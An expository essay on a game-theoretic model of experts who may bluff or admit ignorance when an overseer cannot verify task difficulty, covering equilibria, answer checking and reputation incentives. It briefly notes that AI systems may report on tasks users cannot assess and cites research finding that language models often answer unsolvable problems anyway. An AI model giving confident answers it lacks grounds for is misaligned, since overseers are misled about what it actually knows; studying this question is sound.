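# Truthful reporting by experts when the overseer cannot verify how hard a task is

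## What does the expert know that the overseer does not?

People consult experts on questions they cannot judge for themselves, so they often cannot judge how hard those questions are either. An expert who returns without an answer may have faced a question nobody could answer or may be bad at the job, and one who returns with an answer may have found it or may be bluffing. Economists and political scientists treat this as a problem of strategic communication, the part of game theory concerned with what an informed party chooses to tell a less informed one. The problem is familiar from scientific advice, consulting and forecasting, and it now also arises with AI systems that report on tasks their users may be unable to assess.

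Backus and Little (2020) model this difficulty in *I Don't Know*. In their example, the head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical, and she asks a scientist whether it harms humans. He will find out if the relevant studies contain an answer and he can find and understand them. Otherwise he learns nothing useful, and the agency head, who hears only what he chooses to tell her, cannot see which condition failed. The scientist is the expert, and the agency head is the overseer, who acts on the report and judges the expert. Economics papers usually call the overseer the decision maker.

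### Two hidden facts

The expert is either competent or incompetent, and he knows which. The task is either solvable, meaning that a competent expert will learn the right answer, or unsolvable, meaning that no available expert can learn it. Backus and Little call these tasks "easy" and "hard", although effort plays no part in the model. An incompetent expert never learns anything about the task.

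The expert and the overseer both know three probabilities. The competent share, p_g, is the probability that the expert is competent. The solvable share, p_e, is the probability that the task is solvable. Before any report, the more likely of the two possible answers is right with probability p_1. The expert's competence, the task's solvability and the right answer are independent of one another, so a competent expert is no more likely than an incompetent one to receive a solvable task.

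In the running example, p_g = 0.5, p_e = 0.4 and p_1 = 0.5, so half of all experts are competent, four tasks in ten are solvable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The expert is in one of four situations.

| Situation | What the expert knows | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Nothing about the answer or the task | 1 − p_g | 0.5 |
| Competent, task unsolvable | That no available expert could find the answer | p_g(1 − p_e) | 0.3 |
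| Competent, task solvable, answer 0 | The chemical is harmless | p_g p_e(1 − p_1) | 0.1 |
| Competent, task solvable, answer 1 | The chemical is harmful | p_g p_e p_1 | 0.1 |

Out of 100 experts, only 20 can tell the overseer whether the chemical is harmful. The other 80 are uninformed, but 30 of them are competent. "I don't know" is therefore ambiguous, because competent experts who find no answer in the literature have the same reason to say it as incompetent experts, who are uninformed whatever the literature contains.

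Asking the expert to explain himself does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose competent experts said "I don't know because the evidence is not there" and incompetent ones said "I don't know because I am not up to this". The overseer would choose the same regulation in both cases, since she would learn nothing about the chemical from either explanation. But she would think far better of whoever gave the first one, so every incompetent expert would give it too. Backus and Little conclude that reports alone can never reveal all four situations.

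The two kinds of uninformed expert know equally little about the chemical. Each puts the probability of harm at p_1 and would guess right equally often. But only the competent scientist knows whether the task was solvable, which on this account is part of being an expert. He has read the literature and found no answer, so he can conclude that there was none to find. The incompetent scientist would find nothing whether or not the literature contained an answer, so he still puts the chance that the task is solvable at 0.4, the overseer's initial estimate.

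That is a strong assumption. In practice, a toxicologist who finds nothing may wonder whether he missed a paper, and an incompetent expert may sincerely believe a wrong answer. The main version of the model excludes both possibilities. Backus and Little relax the assumption in a supplement, where competence and a solvable task make useful information more likely but don't guarantee it.

### "Can I do this?" and "can anyone do this?"

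A report of difficulty may answer either "can I do this?" or "can anyone do this?", and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. For a competent expert, the two answers are the same. An incompetent expert can never do the task and cannot tell whether anyone else could, but he can still claim that nobody could have done it.

The overseer has a practical interest in the difference. If only this expert failed, she might look for a better one. If nobody could succeed, she should stop looking and settle for a cautious policy. Suppose that all 80 uninformed experts in the example say "I don't know" and nobody else does. Among them are 20 incompetent experts with solvable tasks, so the probability that the task is solvable falls only from 0.4 to 0.25. In a quarter of these cases a competent colleague would have found the answer. (The model itself gives the overseer no option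 to hire a second expert.)

An unsolvable task may still have a right answer. In the working-paper version of *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) mention a consultant who must estimate demand from data that cannot reveal it, and a pundit who must call an election. Both questions have answers, which a price experiment or the passage of time may reveal. Backus and Little borrow a distinction from engineering between epistemic uncertainty, which the right information would remove, and aleatory uncertainty, which nothing available can remove. They add that uncertainty that is aleatory in one model may be epistemic in another. Asking whether anyone can do a task therefore means asking whether anyone available can do it with the evidence that exists now.

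Research on language models makes a similar distinction. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to give one label to problems that contain a contradiction and another to problems that exceed the model's own ability. The contradictory problems include mazes with an obstacle at a junction that every route must cross. Peng and colleagues report that existing models often treat such problems as merely difficult and answer anyway. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of work on when language models should decline to answer, also treats the answerability of a query separately from the model's confidence in its response. Peng and colleagues use "unsolvable" more strictly than the economic model does, because no one can ever solve a contradictory problem. Their trainers also know which problems are unsolvable, having built and verified them, while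 the overseer does not.

### The order of play and the payoffs

Chance first determines the right answer, the expert's competence and whether the task can be solved. The expert learns what he can in that situation and sends a report. He can send any report without direct penalty, but he cannot prove that it is true; economists call such communication cheap talk. The overseer reads the report and chooses an action. She may then learn more about the task before she forms her opinion of the expert.

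Write ω for the right answer, with ω = 1 if the chemical is harmful and ω = 0 if it is not, and a for the strictness of regulation, anywhere from 0 to 1. The quality of the decision is

1 − (a − ω)².

Full regulation scores 1 if the chemical is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Half-strength regulation scores 0.75 either way, because the penalty is the square of the error, so half the error brings only a quarter of the penalty. An overseer who puts the probability of harm at π expects a quality of 1 − [π(1 − a)² + (1 − π)a²], which is highest at a = π, so she sets the strictness of regulation equal to that probability.

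Decision quality is all the overseer cares about. The expert's payoff is

reputation + γ × decision quality.

The expert's reputation is the overseer's probability, after the report and any later check, that he is competent. The decision stake, γ, is the weight he puts on the quality of her decision relative to his reputation. Given the facts, he wants the same regulation of chemicals as she does. Backus and Little concentrate on small values of γ, reasoning that a policy affecting millions of people usually changes an adviser's own life less than losing his standing would. In the working paper, they also quote the economist Steven Levitt, who had hardly ever heard anyone in a company admit ignorance in front of their boss. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with a small γ.

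The best pattern for the overseer is the honest equilibrium, in which informed experts say what they know and all uninformed experts say "I don't know". Its expected quality is p_g p_e + (1 − p_g p_e)[1 − p_1(1 − p_1)], or 0.80 in the example. Without an expert, she would choose a = 0.5 and expect a quality of 0.75.

An uninformed expert can instead guess, sending a report that an informed expert would send. Suppose all 80 uninformed experts guess, half of them saying "harmful" and half "harmless". An overseer who expects this raises her probability of harm only to 0.6 when she hears "harmful", and average quality falls to 0.76. Four fifths of that loss comes from the 20 experts who know the answer, because she no longer acts fully on what they tell her. If she treated every report as informed, quality would fall to 0.60, and she would do better without an expert.

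The two parts of the expert's payoff have separate origins. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two may prefer different actions. In equilibrium the sender reveals only a range within which the fact lies, and in the most informative equilibrium the receiver does better the closer their preferences are. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999, written in 1982) traces the conflict to careers, because managers' future wages depend on how talented they seem. In one of its examples, only the manager sees which investment projects are available, and any project he proposes becomes a test of his talent. A manager who dislikes risk will then claim that no project was worth proposing, and nobody can refute him. This false report is the opposite of guessing, since the manager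 denies an opportunity he has seen.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert whose payoff depends only on his reputation, not directly on the message he sends. An evaluator receives the message, later observes the truth, and revises her opinion of his ability. The quality of the expert's information varies in their model, but the task has no separate level of difficulty. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) divides this game-theoretic literature by whether the listener makes a decision or evaluates the expert. The overseer in Backus and Little's model does both. Their main addition is solvability, a property of the task that a competent expert can recognise and an incompetent one cannot. The nearest precedents they cite are two papers from the 1980s in which shareholders do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose.

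### Beliefs and equilibrium

The expert has to predict how the overseer will interpret a report before choosing one, and her interpretation depends on who she thinks would send it. In an equilibrium, the expert's prediction and the overseer's belief about the sender are both correct, and neither party could gain by acting differently.

Bayes' rule supplies the overseer's beliefs. Applied to a report, it sets the probability that the expert is competent equal to the competent share of those who send that report. If all uninformed experts say "I don't know", the senders are 30 competent experts and 50 incompetent ones, and without any further check the expert's reputation becomes

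30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375.

In symbols this is p_g(1 − p_e) / [p_g(1 − p_e) + 1 − p_g]. The expert started at 0.5, so the admission lowers his standing but does not destroy it.

Now suppose that half of the incompetent experts guess while the competent ones remain honest. Then 30 competent and 25 incompetent experts say "I don't know", and saying it gives an expert a reputation of about 0.55, higher than the expert started with. If every incompetent expert guesses, only competent experts say "I don't know", and saying it gives a reputation of 1. Admitting ignorance therefore brings a better reputation when fewer incompetent experts do it, which gives them a reason to do it.

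This feedback can make any uniform behaviour unstable. An incompetent expert may prefer to guess if all the others admit ignorance, and to admit ignorance if all the others guess. A mixed strategy, in which experts choose among reports at random with fixed probabilities, can remain stable. An expert will mix only if the reports he uses give him the same payoff, since otherwise he would always send the better one. The probabilities must therefore lead the overseer to beliefs that make those payoffs equal. Experts don't have to randomise deliberately, because small private differences between them, such as a slight distaste for bluffing, can produce the same proportions across many experts.

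Bayes' rule does not determine what the overseer should believe after a report that nobody was expected to send, because with no expected senders, the share who are competent is undefined. If she could believe anything in that case, she could deter almost any deviation by threatening to think the worst of the expert. Backus and Little restrict her beliefs by using Markov sequential equilibrium, which requires experts with identical incentives to behave identically. After an unexpected report, the overseer may hold only beliefs that such behaviour could produce. She cannot, for instance, treat the report as evidence of something that has no bearing on the expert's payoff.

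### What the overseer may find out afterwards

Backus and Little compare four arrangements that differ only in what the overseer knows when she judges the expert. Both parties know in advance which one applies.

Without any checking, the overseer has only the expert's report. Many policy questions are like this, where nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision.

With answer checking, which the literature calls state validation, the overseer later learns the right answer. After the regulation is in force, a long-term health study may establish whether the chemical is harmful. Backus and Little give the example of vaping, which governments must regulate before its long-term effects are known.

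Under difficulty checking, also called difficulty validation, the overseer learns whether the task was solvable but does not necessarily learn the answer. Peer reviewers do something close to this when they judge, without carrying out a study, whether it could work. So does an overseer trained in research methods who has no time to investigate a question herself but can tell afterwards whether the evidence could have supported a firm claim.

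The fourth arrangement gives her both pieces of information. Real checks often provide both too. For example, the result of a very close election shows who won and suggests that nobody could have predicted the winner with confidence.

In the running example, an incompetent expert who declares the chemical harmful is wrong with probability 0.5, which answer checking would reveal. The question he answered was unsolvable with probability 0.6, which difficulty checking would reveal even if his guess happened to be right. The overseer sets the regulation before she learns the result of either check, so a check can improve her decision only if expecting it changes what the expert reports.

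## Do reports of difficulty mean anything if nothing is ever checked?

If the overseer never learns whether the chemical is harmful, or whether anyone could have known, she has to judge the expert by his report alone. Suppose the expert cares only about his reputation (γ = 0) and the overseer expects every expert to report honestly. In the running example, an expert who calls the chemical harmful then has a reputation of 1, because the overseer believes that only informed experts make such claims and that all informed experts are competent. An expert who says "I don't know" has a reputation of 0.375. Full honesty therefore cannot be stable, because each of the 80 uninformed experts could gain 0.625 in reputation by naming an answer, and nothing would later expose him.

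### Proposition 2

Backus and Little show in their Proposition 2 that with γ = 0 and no check, every Markov sequential equilibrium is uninformative. This rules out experts being honest even some of the time, which the failure of full honesty had left open.

Without a check, the expert's payoff from a report is the reputation that follows it, and the overseer attaches the same reputation to a given report whoever sends it. What the expert knows therefore has no effect on his payoff, and experts in all four situations face the same incentives. In a Markov sequential equilibrium, they must then all send any given report with the same probability, which game theorists call babbling. The overseer learns nothing about the chemical, the task or the expert, so she regulates as she would without a report.

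This result is much harsher than the failure of full honesty. Even the 20 informed experts, who would lose nothing by telling the truth, end up telling her nothing. Backus and Little acknowledge that the prediction is extreme because of its extreme premise. A scientist who lives under the regulation he advises on probably cares a little about getting it right, and his claims usually face some later check.

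### Informative reports without any reward for honesty

Most models of this kind use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which still requires self-interested behavior and updating by Bayes' rule but lets experts with identical incentives behave differently. In an appendix, Backus and Little show that this allows informative reports even when γ = 0 and nobody checks anything.

Their condition is that a pattern of reporting can be stable if and only if every report in use leaves the expert's reputation at p_g, the share of experts who are competent. If one report brought a better reputation than another, everyone would switch to it. If all reports bring the same reputation, it has to be p_g, because under Bayes' rule experts' average reputation must equal that share. Competent experts as a group must therefore send each report at exactly the same rate as incompetent experts. The overseer can't learn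 anything about the expert from such reports, but she may still learn something about the task.

The simplest informative case has only two reports, "solvable" and "unsolvable". This case is not in the appendix but follows directly from the model. Competent experts report solvability truthfully, so they say "solvable" with probability p_e. Incompetent experts cannot tell whether a task is solvable, and say "solvable" with the same probability p_e whatever the task. Among 100 experts in the running example, this gives the following numbers.

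| Report | Competent senders | Incompetent senders | Reputation | Senders with a solvable task | Chance that the task is solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solvable" | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 28/40 = 0.7 |
| "Unsolvable" | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 12/60 = 0.2 |

In symbols, the chance that the task is solvable is

p_g + (1 − p_g)p_e after "solvable", and (1 − p_g)p_e after "unsolvable".

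The gap between the two is p_g, the share of experts who are competent. With probability p_g, the report comes from a competent expert, who knows whether the task is solvable. Otherwise the report is unrelated to the task, and the overseer keeps her initial estimate p_e. No other stable pattern can produce a wider gap when γ = 0 and there are no checks, because every report comes from a competent expert with probability p_g.

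A report of difficulty can be informative even if it does not improve the expert's reputation. After "unsolvable", the overseer has more reason to stop looking for an answer than she would after "I don't know" in an honest equilibrium, where the chance of a solvable task is 0.25, because 20 of the 50 incompetent experts now say "solvable" instead. But she learns nothing from either report about whether the chemical is harmful, so she still regulates at half strength and decision quality stays at 0.75. The information would be useful to an overseer who could hire a second expert.

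Backus and Little themselves work with three reports: "harmless", "harmful" and "I don't know". All competent experts are honest, including those who face unsolvable tasks. Incompetent experts must then copy the frequencies of the competent group, so they say "harmless" with probability p_e(1 − p_1), "harmful" with probability p_e p_1, and "I don't know" with probability 1 − p_e. (The printed text drops the factor p_e from the first of these. In the running example, the three printed probabilities would add up to 1.3.)

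With the correct probabilities, 20 of the 100 experts say "harmless", 20 say "harmful" and 60 say "I don't know", and half of each group is competent. After "harmful", the overseer puts the probability of harm at 0.75. Average decision quality is 0.775, compared with 0.75 without an expert and 0.80 in an honest equilibrium, so the overseer gets half the benefit of full honesty. Under the model's payoffs, this fraction always equals the share of experts who are competent. "I don't know" is as informative about the task as "unsolvable" was in the two-report case, because both leave a 0.2 chance that the task is solvable.

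The appendix describes another equilibrium in which all the uninformed experts guess, choosing "harmful" with probability p_1. Reputation again stays at 0.5 after every report, and decision quality is 0.76. Babbling is also an equilibrium. An expert's expected payoff is the same in all of these equilibria, so his incentives don't help predict which one will occur.

### Which equilibria are believable?

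The informative equilibria depend on experts being indifferent between reports. In the two-report case, a competent expert tells the truth even though a lie would give him the same reputation. Suppose that 30 of the incompetent experts say "solvable", rather than 20. Then 20 of the 50 experts who say "solvable" are competent, so that report brings a reputation of 0.4, while "unsolvable" brings 30/50, or 0.6. Every expert now prefers to say "unsolvable", including the 20 competent experts who know that their tasks are solvable. Their payoffs give them no reason to stay truthful while the incompetent experts adjust.

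Backus and Little use purification to turn this into a formal objection. Purification is the game theorist John Harsanyi's idea that small private differences can usually take the place of deliberate randomising. If each expert slightly prefers one report for reasons unrelated to what he knows, almost no expert is indifferent any more, and these preferences decide what each one reports. But the preferences follow the same distribution in all four situations, so the reports do too, and the result is again babbling, in which the overseer learns nothing.

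Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, reaches the same conclusion for a broad class of communication games. If a sender's preferences do not depend on what he knows, then however the receiver responds, the sender can do just as well with a strategy that ignores his knowledge as with one that uses it. If the receiver is also slightly unsure of the sender's preferences, communication fails except by coincidence.

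A dislike of lying works differently, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knows. Backus and Little argue that a vanishingly small, random dislike of lying also destroys the informative equilibria. They mean a dislike of sending a report that doesn't match the expert's information, with the same distribution for competent and incompetent experts. In the three-report case, their argument at least shows that uninformed experts would stop saying "I don't know". Competent or not, they have no answer and find it equally unpleasant to claim one, so both kinds admit ignorance equally often. "I don't know" then brings a reputation of 0.375, while naming an answer brings at least 0.5 on average. A tiny dislike of lying can't make up the difference, so all the uninformed experts guess. Informed experts, however, now strictly prefer to say what they know, so the overseer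 still learns something about the chemical.

In the two-report case, the result depends on what experts count as a lie. A competent expert who calls an unsolvable task "solvable" knows that this is false. An incompetent expert who says the same has no grounds for it, but it could be true for all he knows. Suppose that known falsehoods trouble people more than unfounded claims, and that this difference outweighs their random preferences between the reports. Competent experts then strictly prefer the truth, while incompetent experts remain close to indifferent, and their choices keep the reputations that the two reports bring nearly equal. The equilibrium survives with chances close to 0.7 and 0.2. If bluffing instead feels exactly as bad as lying, an incompetent expert has the same incentives as a competent one with an unsolvable task. "Unsolvable" then brings a reputation of only 0.375, and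 every expert says "solvable".

Barton's general results allow for this kind of survival. He finds that some informative equilibria, though not all, can become stable if the sender's preferences depend even slightly on what the sender knows. To test an equilibrium, he draws a line from each situation to each message the sender uses in it. The lines must connect all the situations and messages without forming a loop. A loop requires the sender to be indifferent between messages in several situations at once, and small changes in preferences will break at least one of these indifferences. He also finds that, with more than two situations, aversion to lying helps only if the sender lies in just one of them or if only one message is ever a lie.

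The two-report equilibrium fits this description. Only incompetent experts use both reports, so the lines form no loop, and only they say things they do not know to be true. The match is suggestive but not a proof, because Barton's receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, while a reputation can take any value between 0 and 1. Barton also warns that good intentions can backfire. In his example, a salesperson can persuade a customer only if the customer risks a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares about the customer will not cause one, so all communication breaks down.

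*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder disturbance, in which the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts but the receiver still knows exactly what those preferences are. With two possible states, no equilibrium that depends on communication survives every small disturbance of this kind, but some survive a whole range of them. In one of the paper's examples, the sender's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, but only the two extremes are robust. The paper also proves that some robust equilibrium always gives the sender his best possible payoff. This does little for an overseer who wants reports of difficulty, because an expert who cares only about reputation expects p_g in every equilibrium and so already gets his best payoff by babbling.

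The Markov restriction is open to a similar complaint. It requires two experts to behave alike only when their incentives are exactly the same, so even the smallest difference in incentives between competent and incompetent uninformed experts would let them behave differently. Many of the excluded equilibria could then return. Backus and Little concede this but call it a red herring. In their view, the restriction requires theorists to state which difference between experts explains a difference in their behaviour. They leave to future work a looser version, suggested by a referee, that would allow for nearly identical incentives.

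Their defence is more convincing as a rule for building models than as a prediction about experts. Proposition 2 shows that concern for reputation gives an expert no reason to be informative when nobody will ever check. It does not show that real experts will babble, because they have other motives, and even weak motives matter when reputation leaves people indifferent. An overseer who relies on unchecked reports of difficulty is relying on those other motives, and she cannot tell from the reports how strong the motives are.

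### How much must the expert care about the decision?

The model already includes one such motive. When the decision stake γ is positive, the expert loses something if a bluff leads to worse regulation. Backus and Little (2020), in *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"*, calculate how large γ must be to make honesty stable without any check.

Suppose again that the overseer expects honesty. An uninformed expert who says "I don't know" has a reputation of 0.375, and the overseer regulates at half strength, which gives a decision quality of 0.75. If he says "harmful" instead, his reputation is 1. But the overseer then regulates fully, and since the chemical is harmful only half the time, expected quality falls to 0.5. He is willing to admit ignorance if

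0.375 + 0.75γ ≥ 1 + 0.5γ,

which means that γ must be at least 2.5. For other values of the three probabilities, the condition is

γ ≥ (1 − p_g) / [(1 − p_g p_e)(1 − p_1)²].

The fraction (1 − p_g)/(1 − p_g p_e) is the reputation an uninformed expert gains by naming an answer. The term (1 − p_1)² is the expected loss in decision quality when he guesses the more likely answer.

A decision stake of 2.5 is a demanding threshold. The difference between the best and worst possible regulation must matter two and a half times as much to the expert as the difference between being proven competent and being proven incompetent with certainty. The threshold is far higher when one answer is already likely. If the chemical is harmful with probability 0.9, an uninformed expert who says "harmful" lowers expected quality only from 0.91 to 0.90, and the threshold rises to 62.5. The expert can then care a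 great deal about the decision and still bluff, because his bluff will probably do no harm. A higher solvable share also raises the threshold, because an uninformed expert is then more likely to be incompetent and loses more by admitting ignorance.

Backus and Little prove that for any positive stake γ below the threshold, every Markov sequential equilibrium is either babbling or one in which all the uninformed experts guess, so a moderate stake does not produce a moderate amount of honesty. They attribute this to two opposing effects. When more uninformed experts say "harmful", that report does less for their reputation, which discourages guessing. But the overseer also reacts less strongly to the report, so each guess does less damage, which encourages guessing. The discouraging effect is strong only when γ is small, and in that case experts still do better by guessing than by admitting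 ignorance.

Even so, a tiny positive stake gives informed experts a strict reason to report what they know, so babbling is no longer the only possibility. If all the uninformed experts guess, the overseer learns a little about the chemical, which raises her decision quality from 0.75 to 0.76, but she never hears "I don't know".

Honesty is possible once γ reaches the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose the overseer expects every uninformed expert to guess, and would take an unexpected "I don't know" as a sign that the expert is uninformed. An uninformed expert who guesses "harmful" then has a reputation of 0.5, compared with 0.375 if he admits ignorance. Because the overseer discounts the claim, he raises the strictness of regulation only from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers the quality the expert expects by just 0.01. The expert therefore keeps guessing unless γ is above 0.125/0.01, or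 12.5. When γ is between 2.5 and 12.5, universal honesty and universal guessing are both stable, and which occurs depends on what the overseer and the experts expect of one another.

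## Is it enough to check whether the expert's answers were right?

Backus and Little prove in their Proposition 3 that if experts care only about reputation (γ = 0), checking their answers never leads any of them to admit ignorance in a Markov sequential equilibrium. This holds even though checking makes bluffing riskier. If the overseer compares the expert's report with a later health study before she judges him, an uninformed scientist who calls the chemical harmful risks being visibly wrong.

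### What a wrong answer reveals

Suppose again that the overseer expects honesty. An uninformed expert who says "I don't know" has a reputation of 0.375 whatever the study finds, because he made no claim to compare with it. If he says "harmful" instead, he is right half the time, and the overseer then takes him for an informed expert, which gives him a reputation of 1. When he is wrong, she realizes that he was guessing.

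An expert who gives a wrong answer cannot have known the right one, but he may still be competent. Knowing that a task is unsolvable doesn't help a competent expert guess, so each report is as risky for him as for an incompetent expert, and the Markov restriction requires them to behave alike. If the 30 competent and 50 incompetent uninformed experts are equally likely to guess, 30 out of every 80 wrong guessers are competent, so a wrong guess gives an expert a reputation of 0.375. The overseer learns only that he was uninformed, which she would also have learned if he had said "I don't know".

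Admitting ignorance therefore earns 0.375, while guessing "harmful" earns at least

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.375 ≈ 0.69.

Answer checking halves the gain from a bluff, from 0.625 to about 0.31, but some gain always remains.

Partial honesty, where only some uninformed experts guess, also fails. Competent and incompetent uninformed experts switch to guessing at the same rate, so saying "I don't know" brings 0.375 no matter how many experts still say it. A wrong guess also brings 0.375, and a right guess always brings more, so every uninformed expert guesses.

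In their supplement, Backus and Little show that honesty still fails when incompetent experts sometimes find the answer. Suppose competent experts solve every easy task and half of the difficult ones, while incompetent experts solve half of the easy tasks and a quarter of the difficult ones. Suppose also that half of all experts are competent and 40% of tasks are easy. If the other experts were honest, saying "I don't know" would give an expert a reputation of 0.32, while guessing would give at least 0.49. The same reasoning applies when competence and difficulty vary continuously, because all experts without the answer are still equally likely to guess it.

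The size of the temptation depends on there being only two possible answers. If the question had ten equally likely answers, a guesser would be right one time in ten and would gain only about 0.06 over an expert who admitted ignorance. Checking answers alone would still not produce honesty, but a much weaker dislike of bluffing could outweigh the gain from guessing.

### Which answer do they guess?

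Proposition 7 gives the frequencies. In every equilibrium that isn't babbling, uninformed experts name the likelier answer with probability

[p_1(1 + p_g p_e) − p_g p_e] / (1 − p_g p_e)

if p_1 is below 1/(1 + p_g p_e), and always name it otherwise. In the running example this gives 0.5, so they guess "harmful" and "harmless" equally often.

Now suppose the chemical is harmful with probability 0.7. The share of experts who know the answer, p_g p_e, is still 0.2, and the formula gives (0.84 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.8.

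| Answer | Share of uninformed experts who give it | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong | Guesser's expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| "Harmless" | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.375 | 0.48 |

A guesser who says "harmful" is right more often but gets less credit, because many other guessers say the same. The two effects balance when 80 per cent of guessers choose "harmful". With no check and a tiny decision stake, only 70 per cent would choose it, so checking answers moves guessers towards the safer answer.

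Because the overseer allows for this guessing, she raises her probability of harm only from 0.7 to 0.75 after "harmful" and lowers it to 0.51 after "harmless". If the chemical is harmful with probability 0.84 or more, all uninformed experts say "harmful". Anyone who says "harmless" must then know it, so she can trust that surprising answer completely, but she learns little from hearing "harmful", as expected.

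### What does answer checking achieve?

Checking answers gives informed experts a reason to tell the truth even if they neither care about the decision nor dislike lying. With γ = 0 and no check, even informed experts babble. In the running example with answer checking, an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful has a reputation of 0.58 if he says so and 0.375 if he says "harmless".

The check raises the quality of the overseer's decision only from 0.75 to 0.76, compared with 0.80 under full honesty. Giving the expert a tiny stake in the decision could achieve the same without any check. Meaningless reporting, or babbling, also remains possible, since an overseer who expects it has nothing to compare with the study.

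Answer checking does more when experts care substantially about the decision. An uninformed expert is willing to admit ignorance if

0.375 + 0.75γ ≥ 0.69 + 0.5γ,

which requires a decision stake of 1.25 (before rounding) instead of 2.5. In general, Backus and Little find that answer checking multiplies the threshold by p_1:

γ ≥ p_1(1 − p_g) / [(1 − p_g p_e)(1 − p_1)²].

The check lowers the threshold most when the two answers are equally likely. If one answer has a prior probability of 0.9, the threshold falls only from 62.5 to 56.25. Below the threshold, every equilibrium is either babbling or universal guessing, as it was without a check.

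Even above the threshold, the overseer may still not get honest reports. Suppose she expects all uninformed experts to guess and treats an unexpected "I don't know" as a sign that the expert is uninformed. In the running example, a guesser then has an expected reputation of 0.48, about 0.10 more than he would get by admitting ignorance, and his guess lowers expected decision quality by only 0.01. He keeps guessing unless γ exceeds about 10.4, compared with 12.5 without answer checking. Checking answers therefore makes honesty much easier to sustain but does little to stop guessing once it is established.

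Backus and Little therefore argue that rewards for correct predictions encourage experts to gather information and keep their personal biases out of their advice, but can also make them admit ignorance less often. Experts can admit ignorance more comfortably when they are paid a flat fee and nobody expects to consult them again.

### Could the overseer assume the worst of a wrong answer?

Proposition 3 depends on the overseer's leniency towards wrong guessers. If she instead concluded that anyone who gave a wrong answer was certainly incompetent, a guesser would have a reputation of 1 when right and 0 when wrong, or p_1 on average. Honesty would then be stable whenever admitting ignorance brought at least as much, that is, if

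p_g(1 − p_e) / (1 − p_g p_e) ≥ p_1.

The running example fails this test, because 0.375 is less than 0.5. The left side is always below p_g, so even the harshest overseer can get honest reports only if the share of competent experts exceeds the prior probability of the more likely answer. With p_e = 0.4 and p_1 = 0.5, at least 62.5 per cent of experts must be competent. If 80 per cent are competent, the threat would work, because admitting ignorance brings a reputation of 0.71 and guessing brings 0.5.

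Backus and Little reject this solution because the threat is not credible. In an honest equilibrium nobody gives a wrong answer, so the overseer never has to act on her harsh belief. If an expert did answer wrongly, she would have no grounds for ruling out that the expert was competent, because competent experts have the same reasons to guess. Game theorists raise the same objection to threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

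As with unchecked reports, this argument weakens if the two kinds of uninformed expert differ even slightly. If competent experts are more reluctant to bluff, perhaps from professional pride, the overseer has some reason to suspect that a wrong guesser is incompetent. She could also commit to a fixed rule, such as never rehiring anyone whose definite answer proves wrong. The rule would not depend on her believing that wrong guessers are less competent. But once the answers had been checked, she would have to turn away wrong guessers and keep experts who had admitted ignorance, even though the two groups might be equally competent and she would then have no reason to treat them differently.

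### Would a long record expose pretenders?

A single check is weak evidence, but an overseer who consults the same expert for years can collect many. Suppose she checks his answers on 20 tasks like the one in the running example, and all uninformed experts guess. A competent expert is right 70 per cent of the time, because he knows the answer to 40 per cent of the questions and guesses half of the rest correctly. An incompetent expert is right 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each right answer multiplies the odds that the expert is competent by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). A competent expert with a typical 14 right answers ends with a reputation of 0.84, and an incompetent one with a typical 10 ends with 0.15.

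So the overseer can learn a good deal from the record about who is pretending, but the pretenders still have no reason to stop. Competent experts are uninformed 60 per cent of the time and incompetent experts always are, so an admission of ignorance also multiplies the odds that the expert is competent by 0.6. An incompetent expert who admitted ignorance 20 times would have a reputation of almost zero. On any task, a guess never hurts the expert's record more than an admission would, and half the time it improves the record.

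This calculation assumes that competent and incompetent experts still behave alike when they are uninformed. That is less obvious over a long career, because a competent expert can expect to do well on solvable tasks in the future. In a note on repeated play, Backus and Little argue that this advantage need not change his behaviour. If the overseer's current opinion of the expert sums up his whole history, they treat the competent expert's better prospects as a fixed amount added to his payoff. He gets that amount whatever he reports today, so it cannot affect which report he chooses, and the Markov restriction still applies.

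However, the better prospects may not be a fixed amount. After admitting ignorance, only a competent expert can repair his reputation when the next solvable task arrives. A temporary loss of standing may therefore hurt him less than it hurts an incompetent expert, and he may be more willing to admit ignorance. If competent experts did so more often, "I don't know" would bring a reputation above 0.375, and some incompetent experts might then find it safe to give that answer too. The note does not cover this case.

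Advisers who want to appear competent tend to shade their reports towards the opinion that everyone already holds, but earlier models of this tendency considered only short careers. Klein and Mylovanov (2017), in *Will truth out?*, find that a sufficiently patient adviser also has incentives to report his true opinion if his career is long enough and some further conditions hold. This result supports the repeated-record objection only indirectly, because reporting an unpopular opinion is not the same as admitting ignorance.

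A good record can also help by reducing the expert's need to prove his competence. If the overseer already thinks the expert is competent with probability 0.84, the decision stake needed for honesty on the next task falls from 1.25 to about 0.49.

### What if every expert has some evidence?

In Backus and Little's model, an expert either knows the answer or has no evidence. Many real experts have hunches that are better than chance, and abler experts have better hunches, so a wrong answer is direct evidence of lower ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen study this situation. In their simplest example, the expert receives a signal pointing to one of two answers and does not know his own ability. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time on average, he reports his signal truthfully as long as each answer has a prior probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If one answer has a prior probability of 0.8,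 an expert whose signal points to the other still believes the first is right with probability 0.63. He would name that answer to protect his reputation, so reports carry no information in equilibrium.

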